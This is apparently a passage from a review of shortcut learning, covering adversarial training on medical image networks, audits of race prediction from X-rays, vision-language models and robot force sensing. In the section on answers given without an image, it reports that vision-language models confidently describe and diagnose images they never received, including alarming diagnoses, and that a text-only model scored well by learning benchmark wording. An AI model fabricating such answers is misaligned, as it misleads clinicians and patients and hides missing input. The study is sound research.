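The method that produced the second pneumonia network is adversarial training. For each training image, the algorithm searches for the permitted perturbation that does most damage, and then adjusts the network to resist it. The variant that Mouton and colleagues used minimizes

error on the original image + 5 × (difference between the predictions for the original and perturbed images)

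A network that summed the 1,024 pixels in the invented example would incur a large penalty, because a change of 2 levels reverses its answer. The penalty would be smaller if the network relied on a feature that a change of 2 levels cannot erase, such as a distinct shadow on the lung. The extra searching makes training take about ten times as much computation.

Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on ordinary scans, scans with adversarial perturbations, and scans corrupted by software in ways such as noise, blur, altered contrast or heavy compression. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two collections with the largest changes.

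| | PathMNIST, standard training | PathMNIST, adversarial training | OctMNIST, standard training | OctMNIST, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scans | 88.55% | 76.08% | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Corrupted scans | 24.89% | 45.78% | 27.72% | 60.90% |
| Attacked scans | 0% | 57.45% | 0% | 59.00% |

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile therefore depends on how many of the scans a network receives are corrupted. On these figures, it raises overall accuracy if more than about 37% of scans are corrupted on PathMNIST, or more than about 24% on OctMNIST. Even then, an accuracy of 45.78% would be of little use to a pathologist. The PathMNIST network was also less accurate on corrupted scans than on attacked ones, so resistance to tiny perturbations does not guarantee resistance to larger, undirected changes.

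PneumoniaMNIST was an exception, because adversarial training did not give the best results on its corrupted X-rays and the network trained only on nonrobust features still performed well on them. An adversary can by definition reverse a nonrobust feature, but blur or noise may leave it intact. A feature is a shortcut only if it fails under a distribution shift that actually occurs, so a nonrobust feature is not always a shortcut.

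The study has several limitations. The images were only 32 pixels on a side, much smaller than the scans clinicians read. The corruptions were artificial, and data from another hospital might have affected the networks differently. Training the standard networks on corrupted images could have narrowed the gap, but the study did not test this. All the networks were the same type of convolutional network. However, doubling the permitted perturbation to 8 levels did not change the overall pattern.

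The loss of accuracy on ordinary images may also be reducible. Ilyas and colleagues constructed a simple problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate one that is not robust. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) presents a variant of adversarial training intended to improve accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

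Adversarial training may also make a network easier to inspect. Mouton and colleagues compared two networks' saliency maps for a CT slice of a right kidney. The adversarially trained network's map concentrated on relevant anatomy and barely changed when they perturbed the slice, while the standard network's map looked almost like noise and changed markedly. Smoothing the standard network's map would not necessarily help, because Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods that force explanations to look sensible can hide features the network uses. They say no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on nonrobust features.

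### Are nonrobust features real?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that success at classification makes a feature truly useful, since networks can also learn to classify by a meaningless pattern planted in the training images. In their view, a real feature should help a network whatever the training method.

Li and colleagues tested robust and nonrobust features with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to match altered copies of the same image, masked image modeling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove added noise. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only nonrobust features, then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved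 with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the three methods and standard supervised training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for nonrobust ones. Adversarial images that fooled one supervised network often fooled others with a different architecture, but seldom fooled networks trained by another method. They conclude that nonrobust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training.

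The comparison with a planted pattern is imperfect, because untouched test images would lack such a pattern but still contain nonrobust features that predict the class. Faint patterns may also do badly under the other methods because a network that learns by filling in patches gains very little from reproducing a difference of 1 or 2 brightness levels, and the noise in diffusion training could hide that difference. The results are compatible with those of Ilyas and colleagues if "real" means predictive in their paper and useful for many purposes in this one. The first sense matters more to a human supervisor when the system in use is a supervised classifier, but a feature that is real in either sense may still fail in other settings.

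Crawford and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that some adversarial perturbations manipulate predictive features of the data, while others exploit what they call adversarial bugs, irregularities in one network. To tell them apart, they train four more networks in the same way from different random starting points. If a perturbation also changes the average prediction of those four, it has probably altered a feature of the data. If it changes only the original network's prediction, it probably exploits a bug.

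The distinction between bugs in the network and features of the data was tested by applying small random rotations, crops and color changes to the attacked images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95% of the time. Adversarial images designed not to fool other networks kept it only 4% of the time, and the attacked network returned to the correct answer for 86% of them. Bugs were common with very small perturbations, but larger ones mostly manipulated features of the data. An adversarial failure therefore doesn't prove that a network relies on a hidden predictive cue, especially if the perturbation was very small.

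Removing nonrobust features from the data is also harder than it first appeared. Ilyas and colleagues rewrote training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network responds to. Standard training on these images produced a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues tried the same method and attacked the resulting network with pixel changes of up to 8 levels. Its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the rewritten images still contained nonrobust features.

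### The spatial frequencies people and networks use

Another way to compare people with networks is by spatial frequency, which describes how finely brightness varies across an image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine texture. The unit is cycles per image, and an octave is a doubling of frequency.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used critical-band masking in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. They added noise to gray, low-contrast photographs of objects in 16 categories, confining the noise to one of seven octave-wide spatial-frequency bands. For each band, they measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band is enough, the observer must depend on that band.

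The 14 people in the study relied on a band of spatial frequencies about one octave wide, typically centered between 28 and 56 cycles per image. The 76 networks used bands two to four times as wide, so noise at some frequencies impaired them while hardly affecting people. Adversarial training made networks more robust but widened their bands further, making them less like the human band.

The same laboratory has more recently measured widths of about 1.5 octaves for people and four octaves for typical networks. In *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (2026), Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues scanned the brains of ten volunteers and found that noise disrupted the decoding of scenes over a similarly narrow band, about two octaves, from the first visual area of the cortex onward. They attribute the narrowness to the visual system rather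 than the images. An ideal observer would use all the available frequencies, so people appear to ignore information that could help them.

Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, tested more than 1,200 models and found that larger ones, and those trained on more varied data, tended to have narrower bands. Several came close to the human width, and one matched the human curve. Models with narrower bands also tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images, with a moderate correlation (−0.4) between band width and accuracy. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization* (2024) compared 48 models and found that no single bias, including band width, correlated with performance across all types of test.

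An intervention gives stronger evidence than these correlations. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), Shao, Ren and colleagues first found that, among networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, those that relied more on the human band withstood attack better, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They then pushed other networks toward that band by scrambling the frequencies outside it in 30% or 50% of the training images. Reliance on the band increased as intended, but robustness fell, and it fell further at 50% than at 30%. Pushing networks toward low frequencies improved robustness only modestly.

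Shao and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a network which frequencies to use but not which patterns to detect within them. Restricting a network to frequencies that people use would therefore not ensure that a supervisor could recognize its cues. For example, two patterns can occupy the same frequency band even though a person would call only one of them an ear.

Blurring images can make a vision model's mistakes more like a person's. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images without retraining the model. They measured error consistency, which is 1 if a model and a person make errors on exactly the same images and 0 if their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts. Blurring raised it from 0.28 to 0.37 for one large model. It also led the model to classify more often by shape when shape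 and texture conflicted. The people in this comparison saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, when human vision favors the lower spatial frequencies that blurring preserves, so a supervisor with time to study an image might agree less with a model that is given blurred ones.

### What people pick up from perturbations

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) showed that people who saw images briefly made more mistakes on adversarially perturbed images than on clean ones. This challenged a common assumption among researchers that such perturbations don't affect people. The experimenters also used upside-down copies of the perturbations as a control, and concluded that added noise alone did not explain the original patterns' effect on perception.

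Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed toward a different class that the photograph did not show, such as cat or truck. When asked which version looked more like a cat, participants tended to choose the one perturbed toward "cat", and when asked about a truck, they tended to choose the other. They could not have done this just by picking the more distorted picture.

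When each pixel changed by at most 2 levels, people made the choice the perturbation predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to create the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with larger perturbations. At 52%, however, one person would have to answer about 5,000 such questions before a standard statistical test would be likely to distinguish the answers from guesses. The cue influences people slightly, but a supervisor could not use it to check a decision.

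Evidence on whether people can predict how machines label more visibly altered images is mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the machine's label, even for images resembling television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the agreement between people and machines to educated guesses based on features such as color. Agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled which images and possible answers were used.

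People may clearly see the effects of some perturbations within the usual limits. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an attack on a model that combines views of an image at several resolutions. When the attack changed images by up to 8 brightness levels, the images that fooled the model quite often looked like the wrong class to people too. This preliminary observation suggests that a fixed number of brightness levels is a poor definition of what people cannot perceive.

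### Testing a particular model

The relabeling experiment shows that common datasets contain imperceptible cues and that networks can learn to predict from them. It does not measure how much a network relies on these cues when visible ones are also available. On PathMNIST, nonrobust features alone gave 59% accuracy, a network that relied mainly on robust features reached 76%, and one that could use all features reached 89%. The two kinds of feature evidently carry much of the same information, so these figures don't show how much a given network relies on each.

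Researchers could test whether a deployed model relies on cues people cannot perceive by attacking it and checking whether the perturbations also fool other networks trained in the same way. That requires the training data and the means to train several copies, which a hospital that has bought a classifier rarely has. The hospital could more easily filter frequencies out of its own images and see when accuracy drops, as auditors have done with X-rays to study how networks infer a patient's race. Filtering would show which frequencies the classifier needs, but not which pattern within them it uses.

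## Audits of medical imaging models

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), the best-known of these X-ray audits, included many tests, frequency filtering among them. The researchers, who regard race as a social construct, trained standard image networks to predict whether patients identified as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays, the networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Their AUC was lower on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81). Radiologists had widely believed that it was almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a medical image.

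The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), explains that if a diagnostic model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images would be unable to tell. A hospital could discover the errors by comparing outcomes between racial groups, but only if it had recorded patients' race and true diagnoses.

### Testing the explanations

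Gichoya and colleagues tested whether the networks had picked up something ordinary that differs on average between groups, such as body size. They gave simple statistical models the suspected cues without any image, and none performed nearly as well as the image networks.

| Cue given without the image | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
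| Diagnostic labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size combined | 0.64 to 0.65 |

They also held some of these cues constant. The image networks still achieved 0.92 to 0.99 within separate bands of body-mass index, and 0.91 to 0.95 among patients with no abnormal finding. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which could explain some of the drop, but disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest.

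The networks may also have used bone density, which is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients and makes bone look brighter on an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues capped the brightness of each image at 60%, and networks trained on the capped images still identified Black patients with an AUC of about 0.95. This is weaker evidence against the bone density explanation than it seems, because they had no way to check how much bone remained visible, and capping a rib's brightness need not erase its outline.

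To locate the cue, the researchers divided X-rays into a three-by-three grid. In the preprint's figures, blacking out any one square left the AUC for White patients at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks that received only one square scored 0.87 or 0.88 when it came from the top row, but 0.60 when it came from the bottom center. The cue is therefore spread widely but not evenly. Saliency maps did not consistently highlight any region.

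In the filtering tests, networks trained on X-rays without their fine detail predicted race well until the images were obviously blurred. Networks trained on fine detail alone did well even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Predictions were better than chance even from X-rays shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, which can show little more than where the picture is light or dark. The cue seems to be as hard to see as the nonrobust features described above, although these tests do not show whether a tiny change to the image could reverse it.

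In the filtering tests, the researchers trained a new network on each kind of altered image, so the results show whether the images still contain the information. They added noise and blur only to the test images, which shows whether an already trained network can still detect it. AUC fell to 0.74–0.80 with noise and 0.64–0.72 with blur.

Gichoya and colleagues also considered whether differences in how staff take X-rays could explain the predictions. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment still predicted race well. They noted that each of the two public datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, came from places that imaged all patients by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". The researchers could not isolate any specific feature that explained the predictions.

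### Partial explanations from later work

Patients at the same hospital do not all have their X-rays taken in the same way. In a posteroanterior view, the beam enters through the back, usually with the patient standing. In an anteroposterior view, it enters through the front, which suits portable machines and patients too ill to get up. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that, in its data, 75.9% of White patients' X-rays were anteroposterior, compared with 68.9% of Black patients'. This difference makes it possible to guess which of the two groups a patient belonged to from the view alone, but with an AUC of just 0.535.

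A network can combine the view with other traces of how staff took the image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites Lotter's 2024 finding that technical settings such as the view contribute substantially to networks' ability to recognize race.

Networks may also identify race partly from shades of gray. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the cue lies in pixel brightness rather than anatomical structure, using counts of how many pixels have each shade, which discard the pixels' positions. Sutariya and Petersen report that these counts alone were enough to identify race. This would help explain why networks could manage with such small or degraded images, but it does not settle whether the shades differ because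 of patients' bodies or because of exposure and processing. Some of the cue may well be anatomical, since the 2023 study, which used generated images, linked predictions of Black race to more conspicuous bones and lower collarbones. Its expert panel warned that social and behavioral differences might confound such findings.

Heart ultrasound gave different results. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on videos from Stanford and tested them there and at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. AUC for race was only 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and fell to 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai, and the researchers concluded that the predictions did not generalize well. AUC for sex also fell, from 0.93 to 0.85, but remained high. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart reached an AUC of just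 0.54 to 0.60 for race.

Duffy and colleagues then showed how a network can appear to recognize race when it is detecting a correlated trait such as sex. They selected videos so that White patients were increasingly likely to be men and other patients increasingly likely to be women. As the imbalance approached 100%, AUC for race rose to about 0.84, roughly what a network achieves when predicting sex. Varying age instead of sex had a similar effect. A list of patients' other illnesses, without any video, predicted race with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the Cedars-Sinai networks did. Confounding of this kind is a convincing explanation for the heart ultrasound results, but a less convincing one for chest X-rays, where age, sex, disease and body size together gave an AUC of at most 0.65 while the images gave more than 0.95.

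To remove several confounders, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, used heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers, matched on age and sex and all scanned at one site. A network identified race correctly 95.9% of the time. Accuracy was still 91.3% with the heart blurred out, but fell to 55.4%, barely better than guessing, when the image was cropped tightly around the heart. Saliency maps mostly highlighted image artifacts and tissue outside the heart, such as fat under the skin. A cardiologist measuring the heart would have little reason to examine either. The heart itself carries some information about race, because experts' outlines of its chambers gave 74.2% accuracy without the scan. The outlines may have preserved the heart's position in the frame, which cropping removed.

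Radiologists might do better than they expect if asked to judge a patient's demographics from an X-ray. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three radiologists judge sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays, balanced across groups. They compared the radiologists with CheXzero, a model that had learned from X-rays without diagnostic labels. Its features predicted female sex with an AUC of 0.92 and Black race with an AUC of 0.78. The radiologists judged sex fairly well, age much less well, and race only marginally better than chance. The comparison favors the model, because the researchers trained an output layer on its features for this task, while the radiologists had no practice. Pfungst needed practice before he could see the head jerk that guided the horse Hans, and this study did not test whether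 practice would help radiologists in the same way.

### Whether the diagnosis uses what the model encodes

CheXzero's features contain information about race, but its diagnoses need not depend on it. In a preprint, Banerjee and colleagues had gone further, inferring from a similar test that disease networks are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions. They trained a network to detect disease, froze all but its final layer, and trained a new final layer to predict race from the same features. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86.

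Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) dispute that inference in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. To illustrate their argument with an invented example, suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, x and y, and its diagnosis depends only on x + y. If x − y differs between racial groups, a new final layer can compute the difference and predict race. But an X-ray with x = 3 and y = 1 gets the same diagnosis as one with x = 1 and y = 3, so the diagnosis does not depend on the difference that reveals race.

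To show how little the test proves, Glocker and colleagues ran it on CheXpert with networks that could not have learned about race from their training.

| Source of the frozen features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
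| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Features learned from everyday photographs revealed race just as accurately as features learned from diagnosing disease. Similarly, Lee and colleagues trained networks to outline the heart, some only on images of Black volunteers and others only on images of White volunteers, and could identify race from every network's features about 95% of the time. Being able to identify race from a network's features is therefore necessary but far from sufficient for showing that its diagnoses use race.

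Glocker and colleagues propose three further checks, one of which is to resample the test patients so that racial groups have similar ages and rates of disease. In the original CheXpert test set, the network wrongly gave a clean result to 23% of Black patients who had some abnormality, against 20% of White patients. After resampling, both figures were 20%, so the disparity probably came from the mix of patients. A disparity in detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained after resampling, with the network catching 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

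Another check was to train one network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease no better than the network trained on disease alone, but its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the AUC obtained from the disease network's frozen features. If the disease network had relied heavily on race, its features would probably have encoded race more strongly than they did.

The last check is whether the directions in which features vary with disease also separate racial groups. Plots showed no obvious overlap, but statistical tests found some association between race and the network's output for pleural effusion. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race. They caution that their methods could miss a weak dependence.

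*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured dependence more directly and in a larger study. The researchers took features from six pretrained image models for 230,697 X-rays. For each patient characteristic, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from it, retrained the diagnostic layer, and recorded how far diagnostic AUC fell. Sex could be predicted from the features with an AUC of 0.942, yet removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Race could be predicted with an AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.774, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.018, the most of any characteristic. Diagnostic AUC fell most for the characteristics most strongly associated with the findings in this hospital's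 patients.

These small losses do not prove that race is irrelevant. After the subtraction, a nonlinear network could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91, so most of the information had survived. Retraining also lets the diagnostic layer compensate with other features. However, when the researchers tried nonlinear removal on five characteristics, they got the same ranking, with race and sex at the bottom.

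Whether a model uses race is a separate question from whether its accuracy differs between racial groups. Across nine models, Kim and colleagues found an average AUC gap of 0.069, at least 30 times the loss from removing race. Models that depended more on race did not have larger gaps. MIT News (2024) reports conflicting evidence from a study in which the models best at predicting demographics had the largest fairness gaps. The researchers suspect that the models use demographic shortcuts. However, they measured how well a model predicts race, which is closer to encoding than to use, and a correlation across models cannot show what causes the gaps. A hospital has reason to act on a gap whether or not the model uses race, but the remedy depends on the cause. Removing race from a model's features would do little about a gap caused by poor labels or a different mix of diseases.

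### Models that recognized the hospital

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks that predicted from knee X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks relied on differences in equipment and on markers of the clinic where the X-ray was taken.

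Suppose 70% of patients at one clinic drink beer and 40% at another clinic of the same size do. A network that can tell which clinic's machine took a knee image, and uses no other information, will predict beer drinking with an AUC of 0.65. The prediction works as long as the patients come from these two clinics. A researcher who saw only the score might start looking for an effect of beer on the knee.

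Attempts to remove these cues had little success. When the researchers stopped a network from using one, it learned another that it had previously ignored. Networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. A supervisor who blocks a shortcut therefore cannot assume that the retrained model uses the intended evidence. The knee study also shows why a high AUC for race was not, by itself, evidence of anatomical differences. However, the race networks kept working at other hospitals, which is hard to explain by clinic markers alone.

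Diagnostic models have used the same kind of shortcut. The pneumonia detector mentioned earlier, which recognized a hospital by a metal token, is from work by Zech and colleagues. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites it alongside COVID-19 models that learned which institution an image came from. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* notes that accuracy in detecting pneumonia varied substantially between hospital systems, as one would expect if the models had learned local cues.

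Radiologists can easily see some of these cues. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists models that took a chest drain as a sign of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a model that relies on it will do best on patients whose doctors already know the diagnosis. A radiologist who sees the drain may still not think to ask whether the model works without it.

### Answers given without an image

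Vision-language models, which accept images and text and reply in text, can take a more extreme shortcut by answering questions about an image they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked such models questions about images without supplying the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the others they tested confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The three models named here date from 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones.

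The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. Diseases were more common in its answers than normal results and refusals combined, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, a clinician might therefore receive an alarming diagnosis with no sign that the image was missing.

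Benchmark scores gave little warning of this. Four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when they received no images. Lucky guesses inflate this figure somewhat. On questions with four options, a model that scored 50% with images and guessed at random without them would keep half its accuracy. But guessing cannot explain the results of a small language model that Asadi and colleagues trained on only the text of a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's creators wrote the questions and answers.

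Here the cue was in text that any supervisor could read. Reading the model's explanation would not have helped, because descriptions of absent images looked the same as descriptions of real ones. A common way to find questions that do not need an image is to ask a model to guess without it. This method will miss some of those questions, because models did markedly worse when told that the image was missing than when left to assume it was there.

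A model that can answer without an image may still use one when it has it, a distinction similar to that between encoded and used information. Results vary between benchmarks and models. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), replacing the images with blank ones reduced the accuracy of all five models tested by roughly 25% and their reasoning scores by 30% to 51%. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) audits eight systems more thoroughly by swapping in other patients' X-rays, covering the relevant regions, and having radiologists read the same altered images. It also includes two language models that receive only the question, one of which outscored two of the systems that received the X-ray.

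### Limits of retrospective audits

All these audits use existing images, so they are cheap and safe to repeat. They can refute a specific claim, such as that a network needs the heart to be visible to identify race from a heart scan, but they are less able to show that a model uses no shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* tested networks on medical images with different parts covered. Accuracy on the masked images gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray networks but none in networks that detect glaucoma from photographs of the eye. The researchers do not conclude that the glaucoma networks are free of shortcuts, because a network can rely on the right region and still use the wrong feature within it.

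An audit alone also cannot establish which cues are legitimate. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, stresses that the view of a chest X-ray is closely associated with the patient's condition. A model that treats a bedside X-ray as a sign of illness is using real information, but that information may not be new to the doctor who ordered the X-ray, and the model could make errors at a hospital that uses portable machines for other reasons.

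Errors in the reference diagnoses are harder to detect. If doctors have systematically missed a disease in one group, a model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate for that group. Glocker and colleagues point out that resampling cannot correct this and that someone would have to re-examine the images carefully. In Kim and colleagues' study, software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, so any error in a report could pass into both the training labels and the audit.

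The studies also share data, which makes their results less independent. The studies led by Gichoya, Glocker, Yang and Sutariya each used the chest X-ray collections MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and Kim and colleagues used only MIMIC-CXR. MIMIC-CXR comes from one Boston hospital and contains a disproportionate share of emergency and intensive-care patients. Kim and colleagues say that no other public set of chest X-rays has the linked health records needed to check their main result elsewhere.

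Finally, tests on old images measure a model's errors, not harm to patients. On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, Yang and colleagues found larger gaps between demographic groups in the model's missed diagnoses than in the radiologists'. But the radiologists worked separately from the model, so the study did not test whether a radiologist who saw the model's answer would correct its mistakes or accept them.

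## Experiments on robots that sense force and motion

Someone watching a robot may have no access to the forces it senses, whereas a radiologist and a diagnostic model work from the same image. But instruments can measure those forces in newtons (one newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams), so researchers can compare what happened with what a viewer could have known.

### What the sensors report

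A force-torque sensor measures the push along three axes and the twist around each of them, so each reading has six numbers. Robots often carry one at the wrist. In *DexForce*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead mounted one at the base of each of two robot fingertips. A tactile sensor has many small measuring points spread over a surface, so it also shows where contact occurs. A robot with neither sensor can estimate force from the current its motors draw, because a motor draws more when it pushes against something than when it makes the same movement in free air.

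Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025), in *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, fitted a robot's tool with two tactile pads, each with 49 sensing points, and estimated the overall force on the arm from the torques at its joints. The pads registered changes as small as 0.5 newtons but missed any contact outside them. The joint estimate covered more of the arm but could not reliably detect changes below 3.3 newtons or distinguish one large push from several small ones.

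Even an accurate force reading can be hard to interpret. In *PACE*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robots to insert plugs and keys. They point out that rising force on an Ethernet plug can mean either that the plug is going in normally, against the resistance of its latch, or that it is jamming.

The policies in these three studies received force readings 10 to 20 times a second. Ordinary video has a higher frame rate than that, so frame rate does not explain why the force can't be seen on camera.

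### What a viewer can infer from video

Video hides force mainly because a robot can press harder without moving. When an operator in the DexForce study pushed a robot's finger against a surface, the recorded position of the fingertip was the same for a small force as for a large one. The robot's controller converts the gap between target and actual position into force, so once the finger is still,

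force = stiffness × (target position − actual position)

The study used a stiffness of 310 newtons per meter, so a target 5 mm below a hard tabletop produces a force of about 1.6 newtons, and a target 10 mm below produces 3.1. The fingertip stays on the tabletop in both cases, so a supervisor could not calculate the force from a video, but could calculate it from a log of target and actual positions.

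Video contains indirect clues about force, such as the deformation of soft objects. Hadi Hosseinabadi (2021), in *Force Sensing in Robot-assisted Keyhole Endoscopy*, notes that experienced surgeons learn to infer force from bending instruments, deformed tissue and stretched sutures. *Unveiling the invisible* describes an experiment in which people who watched someone lift an object adjusted their own grip to its weight before taking it.

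These clues are easy to misread. In *Visual estimation of the force applied by another person* (Ujitoko and Kawabe, 2022), viewers rated the force in clips of a finger pressing an elastic block with about 10, 20 or 29 newtons. In half the clips, the actor deliberately shook the hand slightly. This shaking changed the ratings more than the actual force did, and the depth of the dent hardly mattered. People evidently judge force largely by how much a straining hand trembles. Robot motors do not tremble as muscles do, so a viewer who relies on this cue might mistake a robot's firm grip for a gentle one. The study did not test this, because it used only human hands.

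### Policies with and without force inputs

For the cup experiment, Sarusi collected demonstrations from a person wearing a glove that measured fingertip force. The robot hand had no tactile sensors and estimated its grip from motor current. Sarusi tested the two policies that held the cup every time and a third that received only camera images.

| Inputs to the policy | Cups held | Median grip force | Middle half of trials |
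|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, hand position and force | 25 of 25 | 1.20 N | 0.99–1.50 N |
| Camera and hand position | 25 of 25 | 2.55 N | 2.23–2.62 N |
| Camera only | 0 of 15 | – | – |

A score based on success alone would have given the third policy a low rating but rated the first two as equal. If the object had been one that gives way under a steady grip of 2 newtons, the policy with force inputs would have held it safely in at least three quarters of its trials, while the policy without them would have damaged it in at least three quarters. According to Sarusi, the second policy squeezes harder because it has no input that indicates when its grip is sufficient.

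These figures describe the steady hold after the robot has grasped the cup. The brief peak in force during grasping did not differ significantly between the two policies, and it came close to 5 newtons, the most the estimate could register. An object that breaks at first contact might not survive either policy. Sarusi trained only one network for each set of inputs, so another training run might produce a larger or smaller gap. The force scores came from the same motor currents as one policy's force inputs, so a cup with its own force sensor would provide an independent check.

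Brouwer and colleagues studied a harder task, in which a robot had two minutes to reach into a cabinet crowded with 25 to 28 obstacles, pick up a red object by suction and bring it out. The robot could hardly avoid pushing things aside, but a trial failed if it pushed too hard for too long. The researchers based the limits on the forces that had cracked a plastic cup and buckled a tea box. They trained four policies on the same 100 demonstrations, with or without the tactile and joint-torque readings, and tested each on 40 arrangements of objects.

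The policy with both kinds of force reading succeeded 80% more often than the policy with neither. The researchers counted a failure to react whenever the force exceeded a limit and the tool then moved less than half a centimeter in the next 0.8 seconds. The policy without force inputs failed 412 times, or about 10 times per trial, while the policy with them failed 22 times, or about once every two trials. The count covers every time step, so a single jam could add several failures. The policy without force inputs also took longer, so it had more time in which to fail.

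Unsurprisingly, the policy that could not sense forces ignored them. It also backed away from objects when there was no large force, and it ran out of time more often than any of the others. The person giving the demonstrations had been reacting to force readings and red warnings on a screen. Brouwer and colleagues suspect that the policy, which lacked this information, learned to react to details in the camera image that happened to coincide with the warnings, such as one face of a yellow object. If so, withholding a valid cue led the policy to adopt a shortcut, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

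The value of force inputs varies by task. Chen, Yu and colleagues compared policies on six tasks for one or two robot fingers. Force readings raised the success rate on all six, but the improvement was statistically significant on only three. The largest improvement was in opening an AirPods case, from 1 success in 30 to 17 in 30. A simpler signal showing only whether each finger was touching something was generally no better than the camera alone.

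### Operators who cannot feel the force

Sarusi's demonstrator could feel the cup, and Brouwer and colleagues' demonstrator could see the force on a screen. Chen, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of having neither kind of feedback. An operator guided a robot to insert a two-pin plug, using a handle that could push back with the force at the plug. The researchers collected 162 demonstrations with this feedback and 162 without it, keeping the operator, device and task the same. Average peak force was 10.0 newtons with feedback and 16.7 without it, and the demonstrations without feedback were less consistent.

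They then trained two kinds of policy on each set. The standard policy adds touch readings to its other inputs, while PACE also uses sudden changes in touch to correct movements it has already planned. Both received touch readings whether or not the operator had felt anything.

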